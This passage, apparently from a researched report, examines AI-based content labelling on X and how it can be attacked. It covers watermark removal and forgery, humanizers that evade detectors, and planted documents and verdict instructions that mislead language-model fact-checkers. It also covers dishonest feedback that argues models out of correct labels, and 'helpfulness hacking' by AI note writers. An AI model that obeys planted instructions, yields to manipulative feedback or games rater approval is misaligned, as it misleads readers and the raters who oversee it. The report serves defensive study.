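The posts with shown notes are also an unusual selection. The posts in X's largest feed account for only about 8% of views on the platform. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never have one shown. De and colleagues cite research finding that notes tend to cover subjects that are easy to check. The success rates in this record therefore describe posts that users doubted and that a writer thought it could correct. They are weak evidence of how often a labeller would wrongly mark an ordinary true post if it labelled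 everything.

### Who writes the notes

AI writers' share of the notes rose quickly, and a few accounts supplied most of it:

| Period | Writers | Share of notes written | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 8 AI accounts | Not reported | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 41% | 52% |

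The May figure comes from Indicator, which called the accounts "anonymous bots" and described power as passing to a few hobbyists and researchers. The early operators did include hobbyists. Nathan Young (2025) reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that notes from a program he helped launch had over 700,000 views in three weeks. But DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the system.

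<br>

X introduced Community Notes partly so that no single organisation would decide what needed correcting. Raters can still reject any note, and X has published the code for its note-writing program, which must follow the same submission rules as outside writers. But X now chooses most of the posts on which raters see an AI note, and it writes those notes. If its models consistently miss some kinds of misleading post, raters have no note to approve unless someone else writes one. People do write some of the missing notes, since 30% of posts with a shown note have no AI draft.

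It is harder to tell whether AI writers are driving people away. Human volunteers wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month in Purnell's data, with no clear decline before March, for which the data are incomplete. Miller and colleagues report that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. If X's program still supplied 52% of them, as in June, X showed about 11% fewer notes from everyone else than a year earlier. Some of those came from other AI writers, so X was probably showing fewer human notes than before.

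This estimate combines figures from different months, and it does not prove that volunteers left, since AI may have noted the same posts before they could. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% of noted posts that have only AI notes more favourably, as cases where people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But Laprevotte cites evidence that people are far more likely to write again if X shows their first note. If AI covers the posts where a note is most likely to succeed, fewer newcomers may become the experienced writers and raters the system depends on.

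### Notes about AI origin

Purnell comes closest to counting how many notes concern AI origin. Among the reasons for calling a post misleading, writers ticked "manipulated media" for 39.4% of AI-written notes and 13.3% of human-written notes, or roughly 15% of all notes. The category includes pictures altered without AI, so the share about AI origin is smaller, which fits the 11% that Chrysidis and colleagues found over a longer period. The large majority of notes on X therefore correct something other than how a picture was made.

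AI writers tick that box three times as often as people do, but Li and Bakker's program had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content. It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where it could look up established facts. It had no tool for reading watermarks or finding earlier copies of a picture, and Li and Bakker suggest adding both. With a watermark reader, a note on the generated flood picture could state that Gemini made the image and that the river gauge shows a normal level, with a link to each piece of evidence.

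## Attack tests on watermarks, metadata and detectors

Someone who posts the generated flood picture may try to remove its marks or fool a detector so that it passes as a photograph. A council that neglected its river wall may want people to dismiss a genuine photograph of the flood as AI-made. *MarkSec* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on text watermarks, likewise separates removing a mark from spoofing one, which means producing text that a company's detector wrongly accepts as the company's own. Spoofing can also get a company blamed for harmful content that its system never produced.

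### AI text that imitates a particular writer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how well the detectors available in June 2026 caught AI text that imitates human authors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading language models then wrote new passages in those authors' styles, and also wrote on the same topics from a simple prompt. Epoch AI counted a passage as caught only if the detector gave a clear "AI" verdict at its default setting.

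| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blog posts missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero gave some of the missed passages a "mixed" verdict. Counting those as caught would lower their miss rates to about 6% and 9%, respectively. The results for individual models are less certain, because each model wrote only 33 imitations per genre. For one model, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages.

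A flag from Pangram or GPTZero is still strong evidence that AI wrote a passage, since neither flagged any of the 495 human passages. A missing flag has become weaker evidence that a human wrote it. If a reader thinks a scientific passage is equally likely to be the scientist's own or an AI imitation, and Pangram does not flag it, the chance that AI wrote it falls from 50% to 20%. If the alternative were AI text from a simple prompt instead of an imitation, the chance would fall almost to zero.

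Imitation is also a fairly mild attack compared with rewriting tools, which Epoch AI did not test. In the 2026 test on academic abstracts, a humanizer got about 97% of them past Pangram.

### Human text that looks AI-made

Most robustness tests alter only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same changes to both kinds of text. They tested nine research detectors on two collections of English texts from 2024, and set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of unaltered human texts.

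The most damaging change altered the characters in a text without changing how it looked on the page. One simple detector then flagged 98% of the human texts in one collection as AI-written, and all 1,440 in the other. Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%, respectively. But five of the nine detectors flagged 2% or fewer of the altered human texts in the first collection. When Shill and Nandi gave Fast-DetectGPT a stronger underlying language model, it became more accurate on unaltered texts but flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts, up from 2%.

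A test that altered only the AI texts would have hidden this failure. The simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.75 to nearly 1.00 when only the AI texts had the invisible changes, but fell to 0.58 when the human texts had them too. The detector was reacting to the changes and had become much worse at telling AI texts from human ones. Across the study, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and change looked like improvements when only the AI texts were altered. None was a significant improvement when the human texts were altered too.

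Simple cleaning before scoring reverses the invisible changes. In the case above, it brought the share of human texts wrongly flagged from 98% back to 1%. Cleaning cannot reverse changes to the words themselves:

- Replacing words with synonyms cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. It caused almost no false positives on human texts, so it mainly helps people who want to hide their use of AI.
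- Automatic paraphrasing of whole passages lowered Binoculars' catch rate only to 68%, but Binoculars then also flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts.

Someone who passes on another person's essay could make it look AI-written without changing a visible word. Shill and Nandi did not test commercial detectors, so their results do not show whether this would work on Pangram or GPTZero. A school can guard against it by cleaning every file before checking it and by asking the detector's supplier for false positive rates on altered human texts.

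### Rewriting that changes the facts

Humanizers compete on how often their output escapes detection. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether the rewriting preserves facts. They took 363 rewrites by 11 commercial humanizers from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. A program checked each rewrite against its AI-written source for changed or missing numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and passages in quotation marks.

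Each tool altered at least one such detail in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. The tools altered quotations most often, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word. Nine of the 15 were sample phrases, terms or questions rather than reported speech, so rewording them would not necessarily make a text false. The tools altered numbers or names in 11–58% of documents, and 10 of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth. The tool whose rewrites scored as most human on commercial detectors changed or dropped a number or name in 11 of 19 documents.

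Escaping detection does not seem to require these errors. Tools that escaped more often kept somewhat fewer details, but this could be due to chance. Two tools that rarely fooled the detectors still altered details in about half the documents. An open humanizer kept at least 97% of numbers and names in fact-heavy texts from American government agencies.

Each commercial tool had only 20 eligible documents, and AI systems rather than people validated the checking program. About one in six of the program's flags may be wrong, and it also misses some errors. For example, one rewrite changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program counted the detail as kept because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

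A humanizer can introduce factual errors as well as hide a text's origin. If it changes "the gauge reads two metres" to "the gauge reads three metres", it adds an error that was not in the AI draft. A detector may miss the rewrite, and even if it flags the text as AI-generated, it does not identify the wrong number. A content labeller with the official reading can catch the error, but it has to check the final version, since a fact-check of the draft does not cover errors the humanizer adds later.

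### Removing watermarks from pictures and sound

Developers can add a watermark to a finished picture or build it in while the model generates the picture. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration and processed more than 2.8 million images. No watermark survived every alteration. Many modern ones survived moderate compression, blurring and small crops, but rotating the picture to a steep angle defeated many of them. The most damaging attack was regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture. It pushed results for most watermarks added to finished pictures towards chance, while the best built-in ones held up much better.

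Averaged over the attacks, the watermarks added to finished pictures were still detectable in 59% of the smallest images and 73% of the largest, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Adding a second watermark of the same kind usually erased the first unless the two used different secret keys.

Built-in watermarks can also fail when an attack targets them specifically. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that a removal attack using a single marked picture pushed the detectors' AUROC below 0.1 for four watermarks, where random guessing would score 0.5. One of the four was Gaussian Shading, which was among the most resistant to regeneration in Abud and colleagues' tests. A watermark's robustness score therefore applies only to the attacks researchers tried.

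Regeneration attacks may also improve without any effort by the attacker. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that they get stronger as generative models improve. Zhang and colleagues predicted this alongside their impossibility proof.

Audio watermarks have a similar weakness. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) finds that recent speech watermarks survive ordinary processing but can fail when a neural network they were not trained against re-creates the recording. Training a watermark against several such networks makes it more robust to new ones. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), repeated re-creation cut detection of a well-known watermark from 100% to 11%, while detection of the researchers' own design was still 89%. The comparison somewhat favours the new design, because in the published results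 for milder versions of the attack its detector wrongly flagged 2–3% of unmarked recordings, compared with at most 0.5% for the older one.

### Copying watermarks onto real photographs

A watermark that is hard to remove may still be easy to copy. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading watermarks that outsiders cannot detect without the secret key. An attacker can copy the watermark from a single marked picture without the key. The attacker can then add it to a real photograph, which then looks AI-made, or to a new generated picture, which then appears to come from the company. The table shows the share of forgeries that the checks accepted as genuine when the attacker had access to the same image model as the company.

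| Check | Watermark copied onto a real photograph | Watermark carried into a new picture |
|---|---|---|
| The two watermarks alone | 99–100% | 92–97% |
| An earlier defence | 9–55% | 17–61% |
| The researchers' design | 0% | 1–13% |

Their design stores a coded description of what the original picture showed inside the watermark. If someone copies the watermark from a picture of a cat onto a photograph of a flood, the checker finds a valid watermark with the wrong description, rejects the picture and reports an attempted forgery. In tests, the checker flagged at least 98% of the copies onto real photographs and still accepted 99% or more of genuine marked pictures. The tests on real photographs used only 100 pictures per setting. The design also assumes that attackers cannot use the checker, which rules out a public tool.

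*PP-Mark* (2026) proposes a watermark that anyone can check. It confirms that two older watermarks can be forged, as their detectors accepted 92–97% and 100% of forgeries. PP-Mark's own detector accepted under 1% of pictures with watermarks copied from those two. This is weak evidence that PP-Mark resists copying, because the forgers weren't copying its watermark.

People may have innocent reasons to add a false watermark. AI companies can use watermarks to keep generated pictures out of their training data. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) points out that photographers could copy such a watermark onto real pictures so that companies leave those out too. Anyone who later checked the photographs would find evidence that AI had made them. The watermark studied in the paper resisted removal, so a watermark that is hard to remove is not necessarily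 hard to forge.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for manipulations that make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. Some need no forgery. Someone can use an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph of the flood, and the tool will accurately record that AI changed the picture. If a platform then labels the photograph only as "AI-generated", without showing where the edit was made, it discredits the photograph.

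Linking the watermark to a signed record limits the damage from copied watermarks. In the system that Young and colleagues recommend, the watermark holds an identifier for a record in the company's database. Suppose an attacker copies a watermark from a generated picture onto the genuine flood photograph:

1. The checker reads the identifier and retrieves the signed record of the generated picture.
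2. It computes the hash of the flood photograph and compares it with the hash in the record.
3. The hashes differ, so the checker has no high-confidence result and a public tool shows no AI label.

A tool that read only the watermark would have called the photograph AI-generated. However, an AI-generated picture that a platform has compressed fails the same hash check, so the check prevents wrong labels but also many correct ones.

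An attacker who removes an AI picture's marks can add a false record, signed with a stolen certificate, that describes it as a camera photograph. A checker can reject the record only if somebody has reported the theft and the list of trusted certificates is up to date. Until then, even a careful checker may present the picture as a photograph. Newer versions of the C2PA standard give certificates a security level, so that tools can show how well a signing device protects its key.

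Ordinary, unsigned metadata is easier to abuse. Anyone can change the date on the five-year-old flood photograph to this morning's. Young and colleagues want tools to ignore unsigned metadata. A California law is due to require large platforms to display provenance data from January 2027, and they warn that it could lead platforms to show unsigned metadata, because it accepts any widely adopted specification. Visible labels are weaker still, since people can easily remove them or paste them onto other pictures.

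### Unmarked content and public checkers

Some content never has a mark to attack, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can turn off its watermarking. Some developers train the watermark into the model instead. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that anyone with access to the model's parameters can dilute such a watermark until detection is close to chance. It adds that the limits of watermarking are especially visible in video.

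Signing content on a personal computer has a similar problem, because the owner can modify the program that writes the record. Young and colleagues expect such signing to leave some AI content without a record and to mark some real content as synthetic. From January 2027, California is also due to bar websites that host generative systems from knowingly offering systems that add no hidden marks. This rule would not change copies people have already downloaded.

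Public checkers help attackers as well as readers, and a numerical score gives attackers more information than a yes or no. Young and colleagues recommend using several watermarks or separate keys before opening a watermark checker to the public. For AI detectors, they suggest limiting access to trusted partners, capping the number of queries and hiding the scores. Restricting watermark checkers to trusted partners would conflict with California's requirement that large providers offer a free public tool.

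Developers can harden a detector by training it on the kinds of pictures that fooled it. In Microsoft's experiments, this cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. This training protects against attacks that the developers have thought of. Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes can do more harm.

### What the marks still catch

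Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who was not part of the Microsoft study, expects wide adoption of its approach to make deception "significantly harder", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. He accepts that governments and skilled individuals could get round it, but thinks it would remove a substantial share of misleading content.

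The tests support this for careless users. In Epoch AI's test, detectors caught at least 99% of AI passages written from simple prompts, and many modern image watermarks survived everyday edits. An attacker has to know about the marks, find a way to remove them and accept some loss of quality. Removal can also leave traces. *RemTraceNet* (2026) trained a program to recognise those left by 23 removal methods across ten watermark set-ups, though the program did less well on watermarks it had not seen in training.

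Attackers are also easier to detect when they post many texts. If a humanizer gets 97% of texts past a detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human writing, an account that posts 1,000 humanized texts would get about 30 flags, while one that posts 1,000 human texts would get one or two. A single flag would prove little, but a platform could easily tell the two accounts apart by their totals. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent and that it works as well on short posts as on the longer texts in the tests.

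That advantage disappears when a deceiver needs only one convincing item. If someone removes the marks from a fake flood picture and posts it once from a new account, the platform has no pattern to find. It also has no reliable way to tell that picture from the many genuine photographs that never had marks.

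## Attack tests on content labels

Content labels may be harder to evade than origin labels, because a deceiver has to leave the message readable. If a post falsely claims that a town flooded, a labeller that understands the post can check the river gauge. But an attacker can choose wording that the labeller misjudges, plant false evidence for it to find, or manipulate the people who approve its notes.

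### Rewording a claim

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims using 15 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to popularity and deliberately vague wording. The rewriting rarely changed whether a claim was true. The researchers then gave the rewritten claims, with the correct evidence from Wikipedia, to a small program trained to judge them true or false. The table shows how often the program was right on two collections of claims.

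| Version of the claim | Short claims | Longer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91% | 88% |
| Persuasive rewording, picked at random | 76% | 73% |
| Most damaging persuasive rewording for each claim | 16% | 25% |

The last row is a worst case because the attacker is assumed to see the program's scores. The result is also a reason to limit access to a labeller's scores, as with AI detectors.

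Someone spreading a falsehood needs a false claim to pass as true. Among short false claims that the program had caught in their original form, 31% passed after a random rewording when the program saw only the claim, and 7% when it also had the evidence. When the program had evidence, attacking a speaker's reputation or changing the subject got at most 4% of claims past it. The argument holds to this extent, because a plain false claim stays false however someone presents it, and a labeller with good evidence usually catches it.

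Vague wording was a much more effective attack. When the rewriting turned "50 days" into "approximately one and a half months", or "Thanksgiving" into "holiday season", 38% of the short false claims and 15% of the longer ones passed despite the evidence. Vagueness also made the evidence harder to find. In a separate test of search, the share of the right pages among the top five results fell by 54 percentage points with a keyword search and by 44 with one that compares meanings. For example, a post that says "Water all over the high street again" gives a labeller no date or town to look up, although the poster's neighbours know what it means.

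The program more often made the opposite error, rejecting true claims. When given the evidence, it rejected 39% of the short true claims and 45% of the longer ones after a random rewording, more than it rejected without evidence. This can happen without an attacker, because people often write persuasively about things that are true. On a platform where most posts are accurate, these errors would outnumber the false claims the program accepts. Leite and colleagues also tested two language models, but these and the program were small, and larger models may cope better with rhetoric.

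### Misleading people without a false claim

Leite and colleagues dropped eight other techniques because people who checked the rewritten claims too often reached a different verdict from the original one. That was sensible for their test, but a real deceiver has no reason to keep a claim's truth value fixed. These invented posts about the flood avoid making a plainly false claim:

| Post | What readers may conclude | What a labeller would need |
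|---|---|---|
| "Who told the pump crew to stay at home last night?" | Somebody let the town flood on purpose | The crew's rota, and a decision to treat a question as a claim |
| "The river has flooded three times under this council" (true, but it flooded five times under the last one) | This council is to blame | The longer record, and a judgement that it matters |
| A joke about who "brought the water in", with a local nickname for a minority | The minority is to blame | Knowledge of what the nickname means to the people who use it |
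| "Thinking of everyone on the high street", above the five-year-old photograph | The town flooded today | An earlier copy of the photograph |

The old photograph is the easiest case, because the labeller only has to find an earlier copy. In the other three, the labeller has to judge what the post implies, and an operator worried about mislabelling jokes and opinions may leave such posts unlabelled. Ambiguous wording therefore works as an evasion even if the labeller is very good at checking facts.

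Coded hostility can also cause false alarms. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two collections of posts, one of which emphasises hatred expressed indirectly. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless posts in that collection, compared with 10% in the other. It missed similar shares of the hateful posts (24% and 22%). The collections differ in other ways too, so indirectness may not explain the whole gap in false alarms.

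### Planted evidence

A labeller that searches the web can also be wrong because of what it finds. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that use planted documents, contains 638 claims about politics, health, science, history, entertainment and everyday life. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave each claim one of six verdicts, from "true" to "false", or "uncertain". Each model saw three documents per claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all of them with planted ones. The table gives the share of exactly correct verdicts, averaged over both models and four ways of using each.

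| Planted documents among the three | New misleading passage | Passage arguing for a chosen wrong verdict | Genuine page with key details changed | Passage telling the model what verdict to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 38% | 32% | 28% | 41% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 21% | 33% |
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 9% | 15% |

The starting figure is low partly because "mostly false" counts as wrong if the right answer is "false", but the fall is still steep. Altered copies of real pages did the most damage, probably because they look like a reliable source. In the flood example, this would be a copy of the official gauge page with a different reading.

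The effect of inserting passages with instructions to the model depended heavily on the checking procedure. When Wang and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.4 for a verdict, its accuracy fell from 50% to 41% with one such passage, 8% with two and 2% with three. A procedure that assesses the documents in stages and keeps the final decision separate from the raw text scored 54% with none, 53% with one or two, and 43% with three. But its accuracy fell to 33%, 17% and 6% with one, two and three altered pages, so a labeller that ignores planted instructions can still be misled by planted facts.

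Wang and colleagues gave the documents directly to the models, so their test doesn't show how often an attacker could get a planted page into the search results. Getting one in is probably easiest for a subject few other pages cover, such as this morning's weather in one town.

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, measured how often a search picks up planted text. They added five fluent, misleading sentences per claim to two collections of evidence. The planted sentences made up 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, but between 7% and 35% of the search results. The fact-checking program's F1 score fell by between 1% and 47% of its original value.

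However, the planted sentences were only in the program's training evidence, and the test evidence was clean. The result shows that polluted training material can damage a fact-checker later, but it does not measure how a newly planted web page affects a working one.

Russian propaganda has already reached places where labellers and their human colleagues look. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items of it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's sites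 cited as sources in Wikipedia articles, chatbot answers and Community Notes. These findings don't show how many labels the propaganda has made wrong.

### Misleading feedback

Many moderation systems let a human reviewer challenge a model's decision, and the model then decides again. Lu and colleagues tested what happens if the reviewer is dishonest. The models first judged whether posts were hateful, then received feedback arguing for the wrong answer. The table covers the less indirect of the two collections, where half the posts were hateful.

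| Model | Correct at first | After a flat contradiction | After the most damaging feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 65% | 44% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 22% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 started out equally accurate but responded differently to pressure, so ordinary accuracy did not predict how they would respond. Most models were easier to push into labelling a harmless post hateful than into labelling a hateful post harmless. In the collection of indirect posts, feedback that combined a shifted definition of hate with a false explanation cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on harmless posts from 77% to 45%, and on hateful ones from 76% to 61%. Llama 3.1, by contrast, more readily relabelled hateful posts as harmless.

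Lu and colleagues studied reviewers, but an appeal from the person who wrote the post, or a complaint from a rival, could work in much the same way if it goes to the model. Either person could then use a process meant for correcting mistakes to argue the model out of a correct decision.

### Coordinated rating

On X, an attacker can target the ratings instead of the language model. Simple vote-stuffing fails because a note needs support across viewpoints. But the scoring program infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an attacker with several accounts can give each a different rating history to make their support look like agreement across viewpoints.

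*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X's own Community Notes team, simulated such an attack using X's public data and code. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness scores would have passed the display threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, assuming the added accounts had viewpoints as extreme as any real rater's. The figure was 7.0% with the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached. The same method can push a displayed note back below the threshold. The researchers estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone plans.

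The simulation covered only the core of X's scoring program. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Once a bad note appears, more people see it and can rate it down. The researchers added another defence, which X now uses. It recalculates a note's score using only the ratings of people X asked to rate it, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked 1% of contributors about a note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost around $3,000.

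Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open code on simulated notes and raters. A coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes without any coordination, the system published no helpful notes at all, because the filter that removes unreliable raters had begun to treat the bad ones as the norm.

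X's enrolment data list about 1.4 million participants, so an attack using 12 per cent of all raters would take about 17,000 accounts even if only a tenth of participants rated regularly. Targeting one note takes far less effort. Ordinary partisanship can also resemble an attack. Laprevotte cites research finding that contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. It is hard for the public to notice a buried note, because the post appears without one.

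### Notes written to win ratings

When Li and colleagues proposed AI note writing in 2025, they called the risk of persuasive but inaccurate notes "helpfulness hacking". They expected the risk to grow as models improve, because a better model can assemble credible-looking evidence for almost any claim.

X's note-writing program faces this kind of pressure at nearly every step, from training one of its two writing models to deleting notes that start badly. Miller and colleagues add that it rejects drafts similar to those that recently failed with raters. The program checks sources, so accuracy does count, but the team measured success by whether raters approved the notes.

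The public data show no clear sign of the problem so far. In Purnell's figures, raters who found a note unhelpful called it incorrect 31.9% of the time for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes. Across all ratings, the shares were about 10% for AI notes and 11% for human notes. This is weak reassurance, because raters who are misled by a note won't call it incorrect. AI notes are also longer and cite more sources (2.2 on average, against 1.4 for human notes), which can make them more useful but gives busy raters more to check.

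X already has material for a better test. Its program could submit notes from both writing models on a random 10% of posts. Only one of the models had the extra training on ratings. Independent fact-checkers could assess both notes without knowing which model wrote each one. If the notes from the model with extra training got better ratings but contained more errors, that would be direct evidence of helpfulness hacking.

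### A missing label and a wrong one

An attacker who beats an origin test usually ends up with an unlabelled post whose message is intact, apart from the errors that humanizers sometimes add. An attacker who beats a content labeller may get it to call a false claim true, or somebody else's accurate post false. Readers tend to follow such verdicts even when they are wrong, so a content labeller under an attacker's influence can do more harm than no labeller. Origin tests share some of this risk, since somebody can copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph of a flood, but the label "AI-generated" leaves readers to work out for themselves whether the flood happened.

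A platform can limit the damage by never displaying a "true" verdict. A liar who fools the labeller then only avoids a label, as with an origin test. But attackers can still smear accurate posts as false, and readers no longer see them confirmed as true.

Errors in content labels are easier to correct after an attack than errors in AI labels. Once somebody removes the marks from a generated picture, there may be nothing left to examine, whereas a false claim and the pages a labeller cited stay in public view. If a journalist discovers that a gauge page was a doctored copy, the platform can find every label that relied on it and check those posts again. The attacker also has to reword each claim or plant evidence for it, while a humanizer or a picture-cleaning tool works on almost anything. However, readers who saw the wrong label may never see the correction.

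### What the defences cost

Adding more models helps only if they do not share a weakness. Several models that read the same doctored page may all be misled, so their agreement is weak evidence. In Wang and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the staged procedure that resisted planted instructions used 45% more tokens per correct verdict than a single question, even with clean evidence. Another procedure, which checked each fact separately, used more than four times as many and was no more robust overall.

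Qazi and colleagues built a filter to discard search results that fit poorly with the rest. It caught 70–86% of the planted sentences and recovered 73–80% of the lost performance on one of their two collections, with almost no loss when the evidence was clean. An earlier filter, designed for cruder fakes, caught only 27–38%. But such a filter relies on honest sources outnumbering planted ones. If fifty copied pages report a flood and one local reporter correctly denies it, the reporter's account is the outlier. A labeller could accept only sources on an approved list, but it would then miss many small local outlets, and somebody would have to choose the list.

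Human raters bring knowledge that a model may lack. De and colleagues found that Grok's drafts improved most when people challenged the main claim. But human raters are slow and in short supply. Selvam and colleagues point out that stricter identity checks would keep out some honest contributors, and that a higher threshold would delay good notes. X publishes its ratings and code, which helps attackers as well as the researchers who find weaknesses first. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can judge the argument without researching everything themselves. This could save time, but raters would have to watch for persuasive errors from both AIs.

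Showing the evidence with the label lets any reader catch a misquotation or an odd web address. Checking takes time, and most people scrolling through a feed will not follow the link, but the few who do can alert everyone else if the platform lets them report errors.

Appeals need protection from the attack that Lu and colleagues describe, which uses misleading feedback. Warning the models or telling them to reason first reduced the effect of the feedback but did not remove it. A neutral request to think again did not undo the damage either, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9–14% after such a request. An appeal should therefore go, with the post and the evidence, to a person or a fresh model that has not seen the earlier argument. For a disputed flood photograph, that means paying somebody to check the picture, the gauge and the local news again while the post is still spreading.
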